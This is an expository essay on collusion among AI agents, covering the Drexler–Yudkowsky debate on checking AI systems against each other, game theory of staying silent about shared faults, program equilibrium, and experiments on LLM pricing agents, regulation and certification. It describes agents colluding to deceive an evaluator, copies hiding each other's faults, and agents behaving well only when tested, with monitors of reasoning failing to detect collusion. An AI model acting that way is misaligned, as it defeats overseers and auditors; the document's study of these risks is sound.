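Cahyono's agents told an auditor the truth about partners they had just colluded with. A more capable system might foresee that telling the truth would harm it and keep quiet. In an online exchange that began in 2022, Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people could get honest answers from a group of such systems.

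### The exchange between Drexler and Yudkowsky

Drexler considers systems that answer questions far better than any person could, but that might each be willing to deceive. He would have some propose answers and others criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deceptive answer. The usual objection is that the systems would all collude. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile under conditions that are quite natural to set up, and he lists what makes collusion easier or harder.

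| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plan survives if some systems refuse | The plan fails if any system refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others can barely observe |
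| All the systems know that these conditions hold | The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Developers have ordinary reasons to choose the options in the right-hand column. Varied systems catch more mistakes, a fixed model that starts fresh on each question gives more stable results, and a system needs only the information relevant to its task.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion. He says a critic can't dismiss the whole approach without "something like a theorem" showing that every arrangement fails. A commenter found this standard unhelpful because people choosing a research direction need to know how likely it is to work. Drexler's argument is logically stronger, but a developer must still pick one arrangement and have reason to trust it.

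Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect twenty systems much smarter than people to turn on one another if all of them would gain by cooperating. Each could simulate a range of systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if enough of those seemed likely to cooperate too. People could not take part in this arrangement because they cannot predict the systems well enough.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what they could do to protect anyone from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler answers that they could help people design and test defences before the stronger systems exist. Yudkowsky also dislikes building AI systems to catch each other's lies, because they would have to become good at reasoning about minds and deception. He would prefer a single system that works on a narrow engineering problem and never thinks about minds.

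Much of the disagreement is about what goals the systems would have. Yudkowsky's argument assumes systems with goals beyond answering the current question, since without such goals they would have nothing to gain from a bargain. Drexler points out that a language model is trained to predict text and does not fit naturally into a theory of agents with goals. His description fits a model answering isolated questions fairly well, but an agent trained to run a business for months is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

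### Two arguments from the commenters

One commenter argued that AI systems with different long-term goals would be in a zero-sum conflict, where anything one gains another loses, because each would want control of the future for itself. Another replied that the conflict isn't zero-sum if people can shut both systems down. If control is worth 1 to the system that gets it and 0 to the other, two systems that collude against people and then toss a coin for control can each expect 0.5. Each gets 0 if people shut them both down, so both prefer to collude.

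In a zero-sum conflict, a rival's victory would be worth −1 and a shutdown 0. The coin toss would then also be worth 0, so neither system would gain by colluding. The first commenter answered that some system or group will win in the end, and that an AI system might side with people against a rival because people are just another possible ally. For that to happen, people would need something to offer and a way to convince the system that they would deliver it.

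Another argument is that one truthful system could expose all the others. If twenty systems were deceiving people, and people stopped using any system they caught, each would lose all its users as soon as one of the others told the truth. Each would have to trust nineteen other systems to stay silent, including many it had never communicated with.

A commenter objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberately varying AI systems can make it almost certain that they won't align with one another. The example of dictators doesn't really contradict him, because a coup needs only some of the circle to join, while AI systems avoid exposure only if all of them stay silent.

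### How much patience silence requires

Two hypothetical providers, A and B, sell coding agents with the same hidden security fault, and both know about it. If one exposes the fault and offers a corrected product, it wins many customers for one period while its rival pays refunds. After that, both sell honest products at a lower profit. The profits below are invented and cover one period, with A's listed first.

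| | B stays silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | −10, 25 |
| **A exposes B** | 25, −10 | 6, 6 |

Under the earlier condition for tacit collusion, the providers can sustain silence if δ is at least (25 − 10)/(25 − 6) = 15/19, or about 0.79. This conflict is not zero-sum either, since the two providers together earn 20 by staying silent and 12 by being honest.

A larger reward for exposure or a larger number of sellers raises the threshold. The next table assumes that the sellers, however many there are, earn a total of 20 when silent and 12 when honest, shared equally.

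| Sellers | Exposure earns 25 | Exposure earns 50 | Exposure earns 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.789 | 0.909 | 0.957 |
| **5** | 0.929 | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| **10** | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| **20** | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

The length of a period, here the time rivals need to correct the fault and win back trust, matters just as much. If that takes a year and the interest rate is 10%, the discount factor δ is about 0.91, so two sellers could stay silent about a fault that would earn 25 for whoever exposed it, but five could not. If the rivals could catch up within a month, δ would be about 0.992 and even twenty sellers could stay silent.

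Customers also have to believe the accusation. Suppose they believe it only half the time, and that an accusation they don't believe wins no business but still ends the truce. Exposure then earns 17.5 on average, and the threshold for two sellers falls from 0.79 to 0.65. Silence is therefore easiest to maintain about faults that customers cannot check.

These thresholds assume that no seller expects another to speak first. Even a small chance that another will speak makes silence much less valuable. If twenty systems each face the original profits and have a δ of 0.95, permanent silence is worth 200 to each, and speaking now is worth 139. Suppose that any system exposed by another must pay the 10 in refunds and is permanently replaced. A 2% chance each period that another system will speak then reduces the value of silence to 139, the same as speaking now. The risk reaches 2% if each of the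 nineteen other systems has only about a one in a thousand chance of speaking each period.

This supports the argument about a single truth-teller, provided that the first system to speak survives. But Yudkowsky expects capable systems to predict one another well enough to remove the doubt, perhaps because they are alike or can inspect each other.

### Copies of one model

Two AI agents can be the same model, which makes them more alike than the managers of two firms. They would then often share the same faults, so they would have more to stay silent about. One copy may also fail to notice a fault in the other because it has the same fault.

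Copies might stay silent even if they meet only once. An agent could reason that its copy will probably reach the same conclusion, as Hammond and colleagues describe. If the copy makes the same choice with probability r, then in the game above

expected profit from silence = 10r − 10(1 − r)

expected profit from exposure = 6r + 25(1 − r)

Silence does better when r is at least 35/39, or about 0.90.

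Whether an agent should reason this way is disputed. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would treat its copy's choice as already settled. Exposing the copy earns it 25 instead of 10 if the copy stays silent, and 6 instead of −10 if the copy exposes it, so it would expose the copy either way. An agent that also treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do has a reason to stay silent. One of Drexler's commenters thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely for this reason, and knew of no way to train a model to treat its copy as a stranger.

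Copies also weaken the argument about a single truth-teller. If each of twenty independent systems has a 5% chance of exposing a fault, the chance that all stay silent is about 36%, but that chance rises to 95% if the systems are copies that all make the same decision. Drexler accepts that copies may need to count as one source of information. He adds that developers could rerun a copy many times from the same starting point to see when it deceives, which would make some deceptions unwise.

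Copies of a model rarely behave identically in practice. Agents built on one model have different instructions, owners and records, and in experiments by Fish and colleagues, small changes in the wording of instructions changed prices considerably. Even copies that make the same choice won't necessarily stay silent, since two copies trained to report faults would both report them.

### Programs that read each other's code

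Agents that are not copies might still be able to examine each other before acting. In 1988, Howard introduced the idea of choosing a program whose behaviour depends on the other player's program, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011). In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out what the idea implies.

Each player hands in a program that can read the other's text, and a computer runs both. In the game above, a provider could submit this one:

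*If the rival's program is identical to mine, stay silent. Otherwise, expose the rival.*

When both providers submit it, the texts match, so both stay silent and earn 10. If A submits anything else, B's program exposes A, who can then earn at most 6. Neither provider gains by switching programs, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which providers choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Both stay silent even if they will never meet again and δ is zero, so Drexler's advice to use single decisions would not prevent the collusion.

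Tennenholtz proved that this method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In this game, that payoff is 6 for each provider. Silence is therefore possible but not inevitable, because mutual exposure remains an equilibrium.

The program is brittle. An extra comma in one version would make two providers expose each other even if both wanted to stay silent, and rival firms are unlikely to submit identical text by chance. Later researchers designed programs that respond to what the rival's program does instead of how it is written.

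One of these programs searches for a mathematical proof that its rival will stay silent towards it. It stays silent if it finds a proof within a set length and exposes the rival otherwise. The proof system proves only true statements, so no rival can expose the program while it stays silent. Two copies of the program stay silent towards each other if they can search far enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", it can also prove the statement. The theorem applies to "both stay silent" because a proof of that statement would lead both programs to stay silent. A proof therefore exists for them to find.

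Another method is simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that usually run the rival's program to see what it would do. To avoid simulating each other forever, each has a small probability ε of skipping the simulation and acting at once. In the silence game, such a program could stay silent with probability ε and otherwise copy what its simulated rival does. A provider that always exposes would then earn 25 with probability ε and 6 the rest of the time. Exposure doesn't pay if

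6 + 19ε ≤ 10

so the chance of running the simulation, 1 − ε, must be at least 15/19. This is the same threshold as for δ in the repeated game. Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between programs of this kind and repeated games, with simulation taking the place of a shared history.

Extra rivals also cause problems for simulation. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, so the expected number grows exponentially when ε is less than a half.

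### What can one AI system learn about another?

Rival companies seldom show each other their models, and nobody can yet read a large neural network the way one reads a short program. An agent may know only which company made its rival, or how the rival answers test questions. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied agents with such partial knowledge. They treat collusion as mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. As in the silence example, each system is tempted to report the other.

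Their simulations used eight simple programs. Each program received a signal about its opponent and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one of the programs it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much the signal reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity.

When programs needed to be 80% confident and the signals described behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. In simulations, populations started with random mixtures of programs, and programs that earned more became more common. Every population reached the cooperative equilibrium at 0.48. A transparency of 0.14 was enough if programs needed only 50% confidence, while programs that needed certainty required full transparency.

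Duclaux and colleagues also proved a result that supports Drexler's position. If each player can change what it does without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are the same as in the ordinary game, where players can't read each other's programs. For instance, a system could stay silent in every test a rival runs and still expose the rival when it matters. Systems that can do this have no reason to rely on each other's promises of silence. People who test AI systems for honesty face the same problem.

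Real systems could be on either side of the threshold. Results from eight toy programs cannot show how much transparency two language models would need, but they suggest that a modest change in what AI systems know about each other could have a large effect.

### Language models as readers of code

Language models can interpret programs without proving anything about them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code, because exact program equilibrium is very hard to put into practice.

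Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

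Such accuracy might be just enough for AI systems to stay silent about one another. Suppose two providers in the earlier game each stay silent when they judge the other to be the type that stays silent. If their errors are independent, this earns more than always exposing as long as each judgement is right at least about 83% of the time. But the programs in the test were not written to mislead a reader. An agent that planned to break its promise would disguise its code, and accuracy against disguised code could be much lower. Newer models may be better at both reading code and disguising it.

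In a further experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs that played against each other, and could revise them after seeing the code their opponent had used in the previous match. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive wrote programs meant to mislead, but did not do much better than their opponents.

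After the first match, the programs inspected their opponents' code much less and relied more on their opponents' past behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, many agents ended up with variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They therefore cooperated mostly through a familiar strategy for repeated games, even though they could have used program equilibrium.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kind of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both. The ability to read code did not reliably lead to cooperation, so it would not reliably lead to collusion.

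### Different goals, no shared past and the risk of replacement

The most direct way to stop AI systems from hiding one another's faults is to give them different goals. A critic that gains only by finding faults has no reason to agree to hide them, unless the other systems can offer it more. A commenter asked Yudkowsky why developers couldn't simply have some systems attack the others' work. He agreed that a system might betray another whose goals were the exact opposite of its own, but thought current training methods give developers far too little control over goals to arrange this.

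Two systems' interests don't have to be exactly opposed for one to gain by exposing the other, as the silence game shows. Yudkowsky's doubt about training is harder to answer. Rewarding a model for finding faults teaches it to find them while it is being rewarded, but doesn't guarantee that it will value finding them when it could gain more by staying silent.

Systems without a shared past lack the usual means of building trust. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion stopped whenever a new agent replaced one of the pair. A fixed model that answers one question and keeps no memory also has no later round in which to punish a partner that exposes it. It may not be able to distinguish a real question from a test, as another commenter noted, so lying for a partner is risky.

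But language models from different developers have learned from much of the same text, so they share some background even if they have never interacted. Limits on communication may also fail once models work over the internet. Drexler replied to both points that an approach with several independent obstacles to collusion would survive a few failures. His reply holds if the obstacles fail separately, but it is less reassuring if one very capable system could find a way around all of them.

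The threat of replacement can give AI systems a reason to expose one another or a reason to keep quiet. A system that expects its rivals to report a fault has reason to report it first. But if customers would abandon every system with that fault, including the one that reported it, they all have reason to keep quiet. This is a particular problem with copies of the same system, which tend to share faults.

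### From high prices to silence about faults

Evidence from current agents is mixed. Cahyono's agents did not shield their partners from the auditor. By contrast, Duclaux and colleagues cite two August 2026 reports, by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR, on incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In these incidents, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Those agents shared an aim and were not competing for customers, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether rivals would protect each other, but they do show that agents may cooperate to their own detriment.

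The pricing experiments offer far more data, but only part of it applies to honesty. They show that language-model agents sometimes pass up a gain from competing, even when nobody has told them to collude. Silence about a rival's dishonesty should be easier to reach than a high price in one respect, because agents only have to do nothing, whereas sellers have to find a price that suits all of them. But an agent can also stay silent without colluding, because it never thinks of investigating its rival.

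An agreement to stay silent about faults is more fragile than price-fixing in other respects. Sellers can raise prices again after a price war, but they can't make a disclosed fault secret again. The first seller to disclose a fault also keeps its advantage for longer than one that cuts its price, because correcting a fault usually takes longer than matching a price. An agent trained to be honest can charge a high price without lying, but it would have to act against that training to deny a fault when a customer asks.

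The frequency of high prices in these experiments is therefore a poor estimate of how often rivals would hide each other's faults. In a better test, competing agents would know that they share a fault, customers could check any accusation, and the first agent to accuse another would profit.

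## Rules and designs that keep rivalry and prevent collusion

Customers need information about sellers to check an accusation or notice a broken promise. Some of this information also helps sellers watch one another, which makes collusion easier to sustain. Designers of markets for AI agents therefore have to decide what information to publish, as well as what conduct to forbid.

### Publishing prices and publishing quality

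In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped to strengthen competition, but within a year the average prices of those grades rose by 15% to 20%. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that neither an economic upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and concluded that publication had weakened price competition.

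A concrete producer could previously win a builder's order with a secret discount, but once the figures were published, its rivals would read about it. The earlier formula for imperfect monitoring shows that collusion requires much less patience when rivals notice every price cut. Builders could already ask several producers for quotes, so rivals probably learned more from the published figures than customers did.

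Information about quality has a different effect. If a laboratory publishes how often each coding agent's programs fail, more customers will notice broken promises, which lowers the price at which honesty is profitable. The results don't reveal sellers' secret discounts, and sellers gain nothing by staying silent about a fault the laboratory has already published.

But firms can collude on what they offer as well as on price. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research on three French mobile operators that all avoided selling low-cost plans until a fourth operator entered in 2012. Published quality scores could help such firms check that none of them has improved its product, but a firm that makes an improvement will usually advertise it anyway.

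Customers still need to know prices, but rivals don't have to see all of them. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents only delayed or averaged figures about their competitors. They also describe how the European Commission stopped container shipping lines from announcing non-binding future price rises. Customers lost little because they could not hold a line to such an announcement.

An AI shopping agent can quickly collect a hundred private quotes, so buyers may have less need for public price lists. But a rival seller's agent could pose as a customer to get the same quotes, so private quotes hide discounts from rivals only if sellers can tell who is asking.

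### Written rules and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) tested whether language-model agents obey a ban on collusion when nobody enforces it. Two firms each decided how much to produce of two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed, so they could collude by dividing the market, each making mostly its cheaper good.

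The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others, and ran each of the six pairs 15 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, software enforced the rules.

An ordinary program, not a language model, checked the public output figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good. Another program then applied a published series of penalties, starting with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary ban from the market. A firm could regain good standing once market shares evened out. The agents read a notice of their current status before every decision.

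The design rests on the same logic as a warrant. Collusion stops paying when

p × S ≥ G

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and G is the extra profit from colluding.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each good, than expected under competition.

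| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4)** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Total profit per run** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

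The threat of punishment alone did not stop the agents from breaking the rules. The software penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions in all. Profits were 16% lower than without rules, partly because of the fines.

The software also penalized firms for the two things that the collusion score measures. A firm could have avoided penalties by spreading its output across both goods while still producing too little in total. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, but leave testing this to later work.

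It is also unclear how much the "severe" collusion hurt customers. This experiment builds on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which firms often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. With 85 units of each good on sale, the demand formula gives a price of 57.50, below the competitive price of 63.33.

The profit figures raise the same doubt. Firms without rules earned 79,829 in a whole run. Two competing firms would earn about 2,889 a round between them, so they would reach that total in fewer than 28 rounds. The agents could see up to 30 past rounds. If the runs lasted at least 30 rounds, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than competing firms would have. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63 for them, but this number seems to come from dividing a whole run's profit by the competitive profit for one round.

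The experiment is therefore good evidence that these agents respond far more to enforced penalties than to written rules, but weak evidence that enforcement saved customers money.

### A warning, damages and a new seller

Prices are easier to interpret in the market designed by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in this market for 300 periods. He used both of Fish and colleagues' prompts. The first is cautious, and the second is bold and encourages risky experiments.

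Garra tried three countermeasures, with seven runs for each prompt. The first was a short warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The second was damages that software deducted from a seller's profit. The last was a third seller, a simple program that charged random prices close to 1.47. The table shows the average price charged by the two language-model sellers over the last 50 periods.

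| | Cautious prompt | Bold prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No countermeasure** | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| **Warning** | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| **Damages** | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| **Third seller** | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 |

The warning removed more than half of the cautious sellers' overcharge, and damages removed most of it. The difference between the two treatments could be partly luck because there were so few runs, and Garra calls the results exploratory.

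The damages depended on a running total of each seller's past overcharges, in which older overcharges gradually counted for less. In each period, the software multiplied this total by an estimated probability of detection, which rose when prices had been high for the past 25 periods, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. Sellers saw only the remaining profit. A search of their notes found no clear sign that they knew about the penalty, so they seem to have learned simply that high prices earned them less.

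Agents that knew the formula could have done better. Under its published settings, two sellers who both kept their prices at the monopoly level would each have about 17.4 left per period, compared with 22.3 under competition. But if both charged a steady 1.65, each would keep about 26.9, more than under competition, because the formula penalizes moderate overcharging only lightly. Garra did not claim that his settings were the best, and heavier damages would remove this advantage.

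The damages averaged 4.7% of the cautious sellers' profits at the end of the runs. The third seller had a more drastic effect and pushed prices below the competitive level. Garra doubts that regulators should aim for prices that low. They would also have to bring a real business into the market, a much bigger intervention than changing a prompt or imposing a penalty.

### Telling an agent not to collude

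Whether an instruction works depends heavily on the model that receives it. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) ran the same pricing market with a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two copies told to maximise long-run profit charged 1.67 on average. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the average price rose to 1.90 and profits fell.

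GPT-5.4 followed the instruction much better. Its average price was 1.55 when told only to maximise profit and 1.47, exactly the competitive price, when also told not to collude. The experiment began with prices close to the competitive level, which made that level easier to find, but GPT-5.4 still raised its prices unless it was told not to collude.

These results are compatible with those of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who used other models and a market where it is harder to tell what competition requires. They suggest that a more capable model can follow a simple ban on collusion if it tries to follow its instructions. But the firm that writes the prompt profits from high prices, so it has a reason to leave the ban out.

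A language model was also a poor regulator in these experiments. Riemer and colleagues gave the small DeepSeek model the power to fine the sellers and told it to keep prices low with as few fines as possible. With two sellers, its fines took about 4% of profits but lowered the average price only from 1.67 to 1.64. With three sellers, the average price rose from 1.55 to 1.63.

### Leniency for the first to confess

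Competition authorities often break up human cartels by rewarding the first member who confesses. The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel that the European Commission fined a total of €2.93 billion. Such a reward gives each member reason to worry that another will confess first.

A similar reward could prompt one of two AI providers that share a hidden fault to report it. In the earlier example, a bounty of 25 for the first provider to report would double the gain from reporting and raise the minimum δ needed for both to stay silent from 0.79 to 0.91.

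An agent can respond to this offer only if it knows it has something to report. A seller that has gradually raised its prices without thinking of its rival as a partner has no agreement to report. Idowu and colleagues raise this objection. It is much stronger for prices than for security faults, because an agent can recognise a security fault even if it doesn't understand that it is colluding.

The reward must also serve the agent's goal. Immunity goes to the company that runs the agent, so reporting may not help an agent told to maximise this month's profit. The company might also forbid the agent to report. Someone has to verify each report, because a bounty also rewards false accusations. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Cahyono's agents told an auditor the truth without any reward, so asking agents directly may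 be an easier first step.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version that needs no confession. Under a rule proposed by Banerjee, the first seller to cut its price from a collusive level would receive a revenue guarantee if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. The guarantee should make every seller want to cut first. Prices would then stay low, and the guarantee would not have to be paid.

A language model could understand such a rule by reading it, but a program that learns only by trial and error would have to discover the guarantee by chance before the rule could influence it. The regulator's task would be harder, because it would have to distinguish a rival that is punishing a price cut from one that is merely competing.

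### Penalties, monitoring and market structure

A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if the loss affects the agent's goal and the agent connects the loss with its own actions. The merchants tested by Yang and colleagues often missed that connection until software prompted them to look for it. Programs that learn directly from their profits make it more easily. Idowu and colleagues report that Chica and colleagues added a penalty for high prices to the learning rule of Q-learning agents, and that collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

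A penalty on an agent works only if the agent still exists when the penalty takes effect. A developer can easily replace a punished agent with a fresh copy, so it is safer to fine the operator, which then has a reason to check what the agent is doing.

Monitoring can deter an agent from colluding if it expects to be caught. When Riemer and colleagues told the small DeepSeek sellers that the government was monitoring their behaviour, the average price fell from 1.67 to 1.62. It fell to 1.57 when they said the government was monitoring both behaviour and thoughts, but rose to 1.72 when they said only thoughts were being monitored. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

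Regulators also need a way to tell collusion from coincidence, such as two copies of a model making the same guess. Unlike with a person, they can restore an AI agent to an earlier point, change its rival's last price and see what the agent does. Idowu and colleagues recommend this kind of replay, along with random audits. Replay would require operators to keep complete records and the exact version of the model.

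Changes to a market's structure can hinder collusion even when an agent doesn't know the law, fear a penalty or understand that it is colluding. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, each seller submits one secret offer, so a seller can undercut its partners before they can react. New or different rivals can also disrupt collusion, though the experiments described earlier give mixed results.

Structural measures work only if the agents cannot get the information the designer wants to hide. They might find a rival's prices elsewhere on the internet or send signals through the timing of their offers. Limits on communication can also prevent agents from reporting one another. A market that blocks private messages between sellers should therefore leave them a way to reach customers and auditors.

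### What competition law covers

In the United States, the main law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements (contracts, combinations and conspiracies) that restrain trade. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Two firms that each let an AI agent set prices could end up charging a monopoly price without having agreed to anything.

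If courts punished firms just for charging similar prices, they would punish many innocent ones, since rivals with similar costs often charge similar prices. They would also struggle to say what a firm should do instead, because no judge can order a business to ignore its competitors' prices. Requiring an agreement was a sensible compromise as long as tacit collusion was difficult and people who wanted to collude usually had to talk.

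The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which don't always require an agreement. It has used this power in its case against Amazon, where it alleges that the company's algorithm looked for products whose prices rivals would raise if Amazon raised its own first.

The law applies more easily to shared pricing software than to independent agents. In its lawsuit against RealPage, the Justice Department argued that landlords had shared confidential data through the company's program. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing users' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

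The 12-month delay makes it harder for landlords to use the program to watch one another, just as delayed publication would have made it harder for Danish concrete producers. The settlement does not cover separate AI agents that read rents on public websites and learn not to undercut each other.

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any method that two or more businesses use to recommend or influence prices with competitors' data. Using or distributing such a method as part of an illegal agreement violates the state's competition law, as does coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. The bill also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the businesses acted independently, though the plaintiff must still plausibly claim that there was an agreement.

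New York went further, but only for housing. A law signed in October 2025 forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that combines data from several owners. A separate New York law requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This disclosure does not reveal to rivals what anyone paid.

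Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies used a booking system whose operator sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting.

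The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so a firm cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. But firms in the EU may adapt independently to what they see their rivals doing. If two agents exchange only public prices, European law leaves much the same gap as American law.

### Certifying agents by their behaviour

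At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Riemer and colleagues proposed closing this gap by testing AI agents before firms may use them for market decisions. A firm would have to show that its agent competes in realistic simulations, so nobody would need to prove what the firm or the agent intended.

They reject the alternative of reading an agent's reasoning because of an experiment with the small DeepSeek model. They recorded the model's internal activity at moments that led to more collusion and at moments that led to more competition, and calculated the average difference. Adding or subtracting this difference while the model was reasoning moved its average price between 1.49 and 1.77. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the seller was colluding, but its estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven judge models together did no better.

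This shows that an agent's prices can change without any visible change in its reasoning. But the researchers caused the change by altering the model's internals, which ordinary firms may never do. When they instead told the sellers to collude, the judge's suspicion score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10. Written reasoning can therefore provide evidence of collusion, but a lack of such evidence doesn't rule collusion out.

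The proposed certificate would depend on how much of the possible gain from collusion the agents capture:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. The small DeepSeek sellers that were told not to collude charged nearly the monopoly price, but they priced so badly that they scored only 0.19. The researchers therefore also require prices close to the competitive level.

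The tests would have to be secret and change often, so that developers could not train an agent to pass them. Each agent would face copies of itself as well as rivals known to collude or compete. Certification would cover a fixed prompt template, and a firm that added instructions or retrained the model would lose the certificate.

One objection is that simulated markets are too simple to predict what happens in real ones. Riemer and colleagues reply that nobody can measure excess profit exactly in a real market, because nobody knows the true demand. They also argue that stable competitors and predictable seasons would make collusion easier in real markets. But real markets may also have more sellers and hidden discounts, which would make collusion harder. If the true demand is unknown, it will also be hard to tell whether certified agents compete once firms use them.

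Critics may also ask why an AI agent should face a stricter rule than a manager who lawfully follows a rival's price. The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is hard to achieve and to prove, and AI agents may make it easy to achieve. This argument is persuasive for markets with many sellers but weaker for markets with two, where people in laboratory experiments have often colluded without talking too.

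Riemer and colleagues dispute the view that competition between AI vendors will drive out agents that overcharge. They argue that a vendor's customers are the firms that set the prices, and those firms want higher profits. A vendor whose agents collude well might therefore win business, much as lenient garages did in New York's emissions tests. The certificates would carry the same risk if developers could choose and pay their own testers.

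The largest practical problem is that an agent may recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected an official test and polluted more on the road. An AI agent could similarly compete during certification and collude afterwards, and its written reasoning might not reveal this. Researchers have suggested examining the model's internal activity for signs that it believes it is being tested, but this is still an idea for further research.

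A ban on all uncertified agents would heavily burden small shops that want help with pricing, especially if every new model or prompt needed another test. GPT-5.4's results suggest a less burdensome arrangement, in which a vendor certifies a pricing tool once with a fixed instruction to compete that shops cannot change. The certificate would still cover only prices, so an agent could pass and lie about what it sells.

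### Who answers for an AI seller's false claims?

The law on false claims is easier to apply than the law on collusion, because a customer doesn't have to prove that rivals agreed on anything. An AI agent cannot be sued, so the customer's case depends on whether the business using the agent can deny responsibility for what it says.

Air Canada tried to do so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website said the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

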